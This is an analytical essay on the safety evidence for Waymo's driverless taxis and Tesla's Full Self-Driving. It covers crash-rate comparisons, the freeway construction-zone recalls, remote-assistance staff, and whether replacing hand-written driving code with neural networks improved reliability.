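The method comes from papers that Waymo's researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal. The largest, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. According to eWeek's summary, it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the benchmark and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. An earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with injuries but only 55% fewer crashes reported to the police, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous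 Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reduction in injuries has therefore stayed at about 80% while the mileage grew nearly fortyfold, even though the fleet moved into new cities and its software changed.

The best evidence that doesn't rely on police records comes from insurance. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's taxis with those of human drivers from the same postal areas. The taxis had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Against recent car models, which usually have better safety equipment, the figures were 86% and 90%. This second comparison partly addresses the complaint that Waymo compares new cars with old ones, but not the complaint that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo says it can't remove those drivers from the benchmark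 because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Outside researchers have less data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares crashes per million miles in San Francisco for Uber's human drivers and for self-driving cars. Self-driving cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human drivers, and Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. But Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles in the city by then, and Cruise fewer.

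*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, for every company that reports to the US regulator. This method can't show whether any company crashes more or less often than people do. The paper notes that its approach and the peer-reviewed study agree in direction, because a crash type that falls by a larger percentage than total crashes must also shrink as a share of them.

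Critics mostly object to what the figures leave out. In Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* mentions safety advocates who call the data incomplete. The cities in the comparison have hardly any snow, and the published rates exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. So the evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than human drivers is strong for surface streets in five warm or mild metropolitan areas, but nobody has comparable evidence for freeways or snowstorms.

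### Work zones and school buses

The freeway record is much worse, because cars have driven into closed construction zones rather than because of crashes. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The recall means a software update for the fleet, which Waymo was still developing when it filed the recall. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) lists at least 13 entries into closed freeway sections, six in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. The cars drove past ramp-closure signs, cones and flashing lights.

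Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways in May and later resumed. On 5 November, three of its driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, one of its taxis in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow traffic across all lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company stopped commercial freeway rides in every market the same day but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo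 to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) adds that the department said an earlier restriction and corrective steps after the May incidents had not stopped the pattern of incidents.

Waymo said that the November work-zone entries caused no injuries or collisions, so they add nothing to the crash table. But people work on foot in closed lanes, expecting no traffic, and a car at freeway speed would probably kill anyone it hit. A low crash rate so far is weak evidence that the risk to these workers is small.

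Driverless taxis have also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses, and the failures continued after a school district helped with training. American drivers must stop for a bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Failing to do so is another danger that may not show up in crash figures until a child is hurt.

Neither situation is rare, although the critics would attribute these failures to the long tail. Road crews often close freeway lanes, and school buses stop every school day. In the simple model of the tail, a kind of event stops being a surprise after a single encounter, but here Waymo knew about the problem, worked on it, and saw it happen again. If anything, the record supports Koopman's suspicion that some behaviour is hard to train out of a network. Freeways were also fairly new to the service. As late as November 2025, only customers who had signed up for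 freeway rides could get one.

The model also assumes that the cars in a fleet make mistakes independently. When one human driver misreads a closure, most others will still get it right. Waymo's cars run the same software, so whatever fools one of them is likely to fool the next one to arrive, which probably explains how seven cars made the mistake in one day. A fleet's bad days can therefore be much worse than its average suggests.

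The system already had a checker when all of this happened. Waymo said in its filing that the software gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These explanations point to different remedies.

If the software didn't recognise the zone, a checker with the same perception couldn't have helped. An empty closed lane contains nothing to hit, so a trajectory through it passes any collision test. A rule against entering closed roads would have failed as the network did, because it applies only once something has identified the road as closed.

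If the software recognised the zone and still drove in, the critics have a better case. The fault then lies in how the system ranked two goals, and engineers can set that ranking explicitly. But the right order isn't obvious. A car at 65 mph with a lorry close behind it may be safer entering the start of a closure than stopping in front of it. Work crews also often direct traffic across lines and between cones that would normally mean "keep out", so a blanket ban would stop cars where they were supposed to drive.

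The traffic break is a clearer case of missing common sense. There may have been room to pass the patrol cars without touching them, but a person would know not to try. Marcus's argument for explicit reasoning about unfamiliar situations applies better here than to the work zones.

It isn't known how much of the fix that failed between May and November was retraining and how much was written rules, so these events don't show which method was at fault. A simpler remedy might be to route cars around closed lanes. Road agencies generally know in advance which lanes they will close, so a route planner with a reliable, current list could avoid them even if the cars misinterpreted the cones. This would be a hand-written rule, and it would depend more on good data from the agencies than on reasoning.

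### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Brooks notes at least seven accidents by October, even with the employees on board. The chief executive promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but in November cut the target to about 60. A plan to expand to six more cities by the end of the year also failed.

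In July 2026 Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident. A clean record sounds reassuring, but statisticians have a simple way to work out how much it proves, called the rule of three. It uses the same arithmetic as the 275-million-mile calculation. If a fleet has had no events, its true rate could still be as high as three events over the distance it has driven, with 95% confidence. For Tesla that is

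380,000 / 3 = about 127,000 miles per event.

Waymo's human benchmark has one crash with an injury about every 265,000 miles. The claim is therefore compatible with a car that injures people twice as often as human drivers do. A merely average driver, by the same benchmark, would have a 24% chance of getting through 380,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car as safe as Waymo's would have a 78% chance. Tesla would need about 800,000 miles without one to show that it was better than the benchmark, and about 4.5 million to show that it matched Waymo. (The rule also works in Waymo's favour. If its taxis really had no serious crash in the 100 million miles they drove in the first half of 2026, their rate is below one per 33 million miles, against one per 4.8 million for human drivers.)

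The claim also depends on what counts as notable and as unsupervised. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, wrote in August that Tesla's so-called driverless taxis all had a human driver inside or in a chase car behind, and refused to count them. The figure is also for July, before the crashes involving the Cybercab, the taxi Tesla designed without a steering wheel.

Tesla's driverless record is therefore too short to show whether a system with more learning and less written code can match Waymo's. Its software comes from Tesla's driver-assistance system, which has driven much further, but under human supervision.

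Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its own vehicles without a steering wheel or other driver controls. At the end of 2025 it was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied, and Brooks put it about two years behind Waymo. By August 2026 it covered more of San Francisco, but Brooks still didn't consider it really open to the public. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis. Their growth is some evidence against a worldwide stall. It doesn't help to compare their safety with Waymo's, though, and the American reporting rules that allow Waymo's crashes to be counted don't apply in China.

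### The people behind the cars

Brooks makes the most developed argument against calling these taxis driverless. He argues that companies promising self-driving taxis meant cars that would drive themselves, whereas Waymo's cars depend on three groups of people. Customer agents talk to riders and hear about faults. Remote staff give the cars instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers, who find the jobs through an app called Honk, are paid about $20 to go to a stuck car and close a door that a passenger has left open.

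In November 2025 Brooks saw a Waymo come down the steep street outside his house in San Francisco while a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a lorry. The load stuck out past the side of the lorry, and the car tried to squeeze by. He walked towards it until it backed up. It tried twice more, then waited, turned round in stages and left. He infers that it had finally sent a request for help and that somebody had told it where to go. He writes that any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round straight away.

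Waymo replies that remote assistance gives the car information about unusual situations and has been part of the design from the beginning, and that an independent audit found the programme in line with industry practice. A car that gets this kind of help still counts as Level 4 on the industry's own scale. Brooks reads Level 4 more strictly, to mean that the car will never need a person to get it out of trouble.

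Knowing how often staff intervene would answer much of this question, but the companies don't publicize it. Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles, but he gives no source. Cruise admitted that its staff intervened a few percent of the time, but its system was different from Waymo's and weaker. The clearest evidence of Waymo's practice comes from the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. According to the company's account, which Brooks quotes, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" first. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requested checks at once that a backlog built up and cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had set up these checks when its fleet was much smaller. It responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

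Cars could ask for help often without needing many people to answer. If each car asks once every five miles and an answer takes half a minute, four million miles a week would produce 800,000 requests and about 6,700 hours of work. That would take about 40 people on duty at any moment for nearly 4,000 cars. The request rate and answer time are guesses, but they show how a company could save nearly all of its drivers' wages and still depend on its staff. A power cut is so damaging because many cars need help at once. If 200 cars ask in the same minute, those 40 people need two and a half minutes to answer them all, and every waiting car may be blocking a junction, which creates more work. Other events can cause similar trouble. On 4 July 2026, Brooks reports, Waymo's cars caused traffic jams lasting several hours across the north side of San Francisco as crowds gathered for the fireworks.

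Remote staff have a limited effect on the crash figures because they respond when a car has detected a problem and requested help. They don't watch the road and can't brake for a child who runs out from behind a van. Waymo's low injury rate in sudden emergencies is therefore mostly due to its software. Staff probably do help by getting cars out of confusing places before something worse happens, so the overall injury rate might be higher without them. As the work zones show, though, a car won't request help if it doesn't detect that it has entered a closed road.

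Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make a profit, and so whether they survive. Whether they will be profitable is a better question than whether they deserve to be called driverless, because it is still unsettled.

His own forecasts have a mixed record. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he didn't count it because it used remote staff. He also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In August 2026 he relaxed the terms to allow remote staff and declared himself right more than a year early, since he couldn't see Waymo going from ten cities to 50 in 2027. Waymo has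 since passed ten, but even if it started 2027 with 15, it would have to more than triple that number within the year to prove him wrong.

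## The record of driver-assistance systems

Tesla's taxi service is too new to test the critics' argument, but the driver-assistance software behind it has covered billions of miles in customers' cars. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written code that chose the car's path with a neural network. This change is the industry's closest equivalent to a before-and-after test of hand-written rules, although the data make it a poor test.

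### Tesla replaces its driving code

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), now sold as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions while the owner supervises. Autopilot, an older and simpler Tesla product, mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front.

Before version 12 of FSD, neural networks used camera images to identify what was on the road, and explicit code did most of the planning. Tesla announced in 2023 that it would switch to an approach like Wayve's, according to Fortune (2025). Version 12, which Tesla said replaced more than 300,000 lines of code, reached most customers in the spring of 2024. At first the new network drove only on city streets, but it replaced the highway code late that year.

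Tesla's reason for the change was that human values are hard to codify. In an example reported by Teslarati, its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, described a driver who can either go through a puddle or swing briefly into an empty oncoming lane. A formula-based planner needs a penalty for the puddle and another for crossing the line, and the right penalties depend on how deep the water is, how far ahead the road is clear and whether the splash would soak somebody on the pavement. Elluswamy wrote that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", and that a network trained on human driving learns how people settle them.

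Tesla's system also picks up other habits of human drivers, such as speeding. In *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, Tesla asks to let the car exceed the speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. It supports this with 708 samples in which the system went over the detected limit, and reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases the system drove no faster than the median car around it. Tesla also describes its network as incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations".

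Cars running Tesla's older, hand-written code also broke traffic laws. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because it had deliberately programmed a feature that let them roll slowly through stop signs. A year later it recalled about 363,000, partly because they could drive straight on from a turn-only lane. An engineer can remove a rolling-stop feature with a short edit, which is an advantage of hand-written rules.

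### Crash rates before and after

The dossier gives crash counts for January to October of 2024 and 2025, for North American cars with Tesla's newest computer at the time. A crash counts as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint fires. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. The company prepared the data in an audit with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*, reports that the RDW's own data experts re-ran the statistical analysis, so the arithmetic is probably sound.

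Sorting the counts by the software of the time gives this:

| Roads and period | What chose the path | Million miles | Major crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other roads, January to March 2024 | mostly hand-written code | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Other roads, April to October 2024 | network, version 12 | 124 | 71 | 0.57 |
| Other roads, January to October 2025 | network, mostly version 13 | 706 | 240 | 0.34 |
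| Highways, January to October 2024 | mostly hand-written code | 288 | 29 | 0.10 |
| Highways, January to October 2025 | network | 1,206 | 142 | 0.12 |

Only six off-highway crashes were recorded before version 12. That count is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 0.22 to 1.30 per million miles, so the first row can't show whether version 12 was better or worse than the code it replaced. The clear improvement came a year later, when a better network replaced the earlier one and the crash rate fell by about 41%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that drop. The crash rate of manually driven Teslas fell by only 2% to 10% on the same kinds of road.

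The highway figures are a fairer test, because the software for highway driving changed between the two periods. Major crashes per mile rose by 17%, but the first period had only 29 of them, so the data are consistent with anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. Minor crashes (an abrupt change in speed of at least 8 km/h, with no airbag deployment) were more common, and their rate fell only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.40 per million miles. Replacing the highway software seems to have made little difference to how often supervised cars crashed.

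### What a supervised crash rate measures

The software may have improved despite that flat result, because drivers may have become less attentive. Suppose one version makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99.9% of these mistakes. The next version makes one every 10,000 miles, but drivers have come to trust it and catch only 99%. Both versions crash once per million miles.

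Counting how often drivers have to step in would be the best way to separate the two. Tesla writes in the dossier that disengagements, in which the driver takes over, have become less frequent, but the study it cites is about driver fatigue. There is little independent evidence. In 2024 the firm AMCI Testing drove more than 1,000 miles on version 12.5 and intervened over 75 times, about once every 13 miles. Volunteers also log their drives on a public tracker, but they choose which drives to log and judge for themselves which interventions were critical.

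Tesla's European tests allow a rough estimate of how often drivers have to take over. Trained drivers repeated fixed routes through six cities, which Tesla had picked for their difficulty and had not used in training. Tesla scored every traffic light, crossing or roundabout as a separate test, which failed if the driver had to take over for safety or to avoid breaking a traffic law. About 99% of the tests passed and 2,267 failed. The routes and the number of runs come to about 14,200 miles, so there was about one failure every six miles. Tesla probably counted some takeovers twice, for example at a junction with both a light and a crossing, but failures at traffic lights alone amount to one every 17 miles. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical, and many were presumably things like using a bus lane. It did not count takeovers between the test locations.

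A trained driver needed to correct the system every 6 to 17 miles on hard city routes, while American owners had a major crash about once in 2.9 million miles on non-highway roads. Most corrections don't prevent a crash, but the gap is wide enough that human drivers could be responsible for much of the safety record.

The car has another safeguard as well. Automatic emergency braking, which Tesla treats as a separate safety feature, came on about once every 28,000 miles of FSD driving in 2025. The crash rate therefore measures the network, the emergency brake and the owner together. (It also means that Tesla's cars still have something like a checker, although the dossier doesn't set out how much of it is learned.)

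Emergency braking rates give some indication of how much the owner contributes. On small local roads in North America, the emergency brake came on 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving. In Europe, Tesla's test drivers are told to touch the controls as little as possible, and the company says their results show the system's "true performance". On local roads there, the emergency brake came on slightly more often with FSD than with customers driving, at 683 times per million miles against 654. This finding is based on 37 events, and the system did much better than manual driving on larger European roads. Europe's narrow streets may be harder for the system, or American owners may brake or switch it off before the emergency brake is needed.

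Crash comparisons also depend on where people use the system. In 2025, FSD drove 63% of its miles on highways, where crashes are rarer, compared with 46% for manual driving. Across all roads, FSD had 61% fewer major crashes per mile than manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. The reduction would have been 48% if FSD had driven the same mix of roads as those cars, with its crash rate on each type of road unchanged.

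Even 48% may be too high, because owners can drive themselves in heavy snow or through roadworks and leave the easier miles to the software. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the scene is, and that its comparison doesn't prove cause and effect.

Tesla's public statements have been much bolder. According to a letter from two senators, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June, Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and its chief executive used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. The senators object that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for a broader category, crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. The dossier avoids both problems by comparing Teslas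 with Teslas, but it could still miss some crashes, because Tesla may never receive the data if a crash destroys the car's communications.

### The federal crash reports

A company's figures can be checked against the crash reports it must file by law. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required carmakers to report any crash that hurt or killed someone, or led to a vehicle being towed, if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found 236 such reports from Tesla for July 2026, up from 135 in March and the most it had filed for any month. Four of the crashes killed a total of seven people.

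These numbers can't show whether the system is getting worse. The regulator doesn't collect mileage, and a 75% rise in crashes over four months would leave the crash rate unchanged if mileage also rose by 75%. That is plausible, since FSD mileage on Tesla's newest cars rose by 69% between the first and third quarters of 2025. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports, according to Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026), but it probably also has the most assisted miles.

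The reports also don't show which software was driving. Tesla blacks out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was one the system was meant for. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions. In one of the July crashes, a Tesla in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, turned left across the path of a motorcycle, and three people died. Autopilot doesn't make turns at junctions, so FSD was presumably driving, but the public file doesn't show this. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem in cases that came to light in November.

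The 30-second window also includes crashes that the software didn't cause. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* (Law360) reports the NTSB's finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system. Such a crash still meets the reporting rule. Law360 calls the system Autopilot, while *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) calls it Full Self-Driving. Tesla's five-second window can leave out crashes that the software did cause. If the software steers the car into danger and the driver takes over eight seconds before the impact, Tesla's statistics don't count the crash against FSD.

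### What federal investigators have found

Investigators can demand details that the public reports leave out. NHTSA has two large investigations of FSD open, each into a different kind of failure.

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Tesla cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists six crashes in which a car entered a junction on a red light. It also lists cars that turned into oncoming lanes and cars that went straight from turn-only lanes, the fault that had led Tesla to recall its older software. By December there were 80 reports, according to EVMagz. Stocktwits' *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* reports that Tesla then told NHTSA it had 8,313 records to review, though its keyword search had also returned many unrelated to violations.

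"Don't enter on red" is about the easiest rule of the road to write down, so these are the cases where the critics' remedy is most likely to work. Whether a written rule would have worked depends on what the car detected. In some complaints, the screen showed the wrong colour for the light, and a rule using the same information would have let the car through. In others, the car stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. That suggests it had detected the red light, or at least some reason to stop, and a simple check might well have kept it from moving.

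Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there. A repeatable mistake at one place is easier to fix than a random one, but the whole fleet is likely to make it, as with Waymo's work zones. Railway crossings pose a similar problem. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reports one driver's account that version 14.3.7 failed to stop at an active crossing in August 2026. This is a single anecdote, but it involves recent software and a situation that a written rule covers easily.

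The other investigation concerns poor visibility, where rules would help much less. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla began dropping radar in 2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust or mist. The software is supposed to detect when its cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, it gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

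In March 2026 NHTSA moved this case to the stage that usually comes before a recall and widened it to 3.2 million cars. Tesla told the agency that an improved warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so the new planner can't have caused it. Either a learned or a rule-based planner would have driven into a vehicle that the cameras had missed. Radar might have detected the vehicle, and a written rule could then have acted on the signal.

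### Wayve and the Chinese carmakers

Wayve never had a large body of driving code to replace. According to Understanding AI, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told an interviewer that the company's first pitch, in 2017, argued against the usual practice of splitting driving into components and largely engineering them by hand. Kendall also recalled that when he met Elon Musk a couple of years before Tesla switched to end-to-end learning, Musk didn't believe it would work.

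Wayve argues that its single network can move to new cities more easily. It also says it uses simulation to improve the "latent representations" (learned internal values) of its Emergency Reflex. The Emergency Reflex may be the "safety expert" in Wayve's diagram. If so, the safety expert is at least partly learned, and so quite unlike the written limits Shladover asked for. Understanding AI found no details of how the safety expert works.

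Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in its driver-assistance system from its 2027 financial year. Wayve can't offer a crash record on anything like Tesla's scale until a carmaker has sold such cars in large numbers. Wayve's history counts a little against the strongest version of Tesla's case. If hand-written code had been the industry's main obstacle, Wayve, which avoided it from 2017, might have reached customers sooner, though it had far less money and data than Tesla or Waymo.

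Chinese companies quickly followed Tesla, but they describe different components around the network. Huawei, which supplies several car brands, introduced its end-to-end design in 2024 with what it called an instinctive safety network, meant to guarantee a minimum standard of behaviour. Li Auto said its 2024 network went from sensor data to trajectory with no rules in between, and worked alongside a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. Xpeng and the supplier Momenta have also moved planning into neural networks.

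Li Auto comes closest to claiming that it has removed the rules, but its description covers only the steps from sensor input to planned trajectory. A car with a rule-free planner can still have emergency braking or a check on the finished trajectory. These announcements show that carmakers prefer learned planners, but they don't establish whether those planners are safer without hand-written rules as a backstop.

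### Did removing the rules help?

Tesla's case is much stronger for capability than for reliability. In the first quarter of 2024, 27% of FSD miles on the newest cars were off the highway. By October 2025 the figure was 38%, and owners had driven more than five times as many off-highway miles in the first ten months of 2025 as in the same months of 2024. Owners can switch the system off whenever they like, so this is fair evidence that it became more useful in town. But some of the growth came from Tesla selling more cars with the new computer and giving American owners a free month of FSD in the spring of 2024, just as version 12 arrived.

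The system also seems to transfer well to new places. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved it for ordinary owners in April 2026 after examining it for a year and a half and conducting more than 1,000 test runs. Tesla's training data included about two million miles of careful human driving in Europe. Adapting hand-written code to Amsterdam's cyclists, Rome's junctions and Germany's priority rules would probably have taken far more engineering.

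The approval is weaker evidence about safety. The RDW reported 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents, which by the rule of three implies a rate below one per eight million kilometres. But drivers were supervising, and EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026) notes that European and American cars run different software. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, has asked the RDW to publish evidence that FSD adds anything beyond the crash-avoidance systems that European law already requires.

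The highway figures show no clear gain in reliability from replacing the code with a network, and the improvement on other roads came from a later version of the network. Removing the code may have made that improvement possible, since engineers could then improve the planner with more data and a larger network instead of writing more conditions. The crash data can't confirm this, because nobody knows how well the old code would have done with another year of work. In late 2026, nearly three years after the change, Tesla still requires owners to watch the road.
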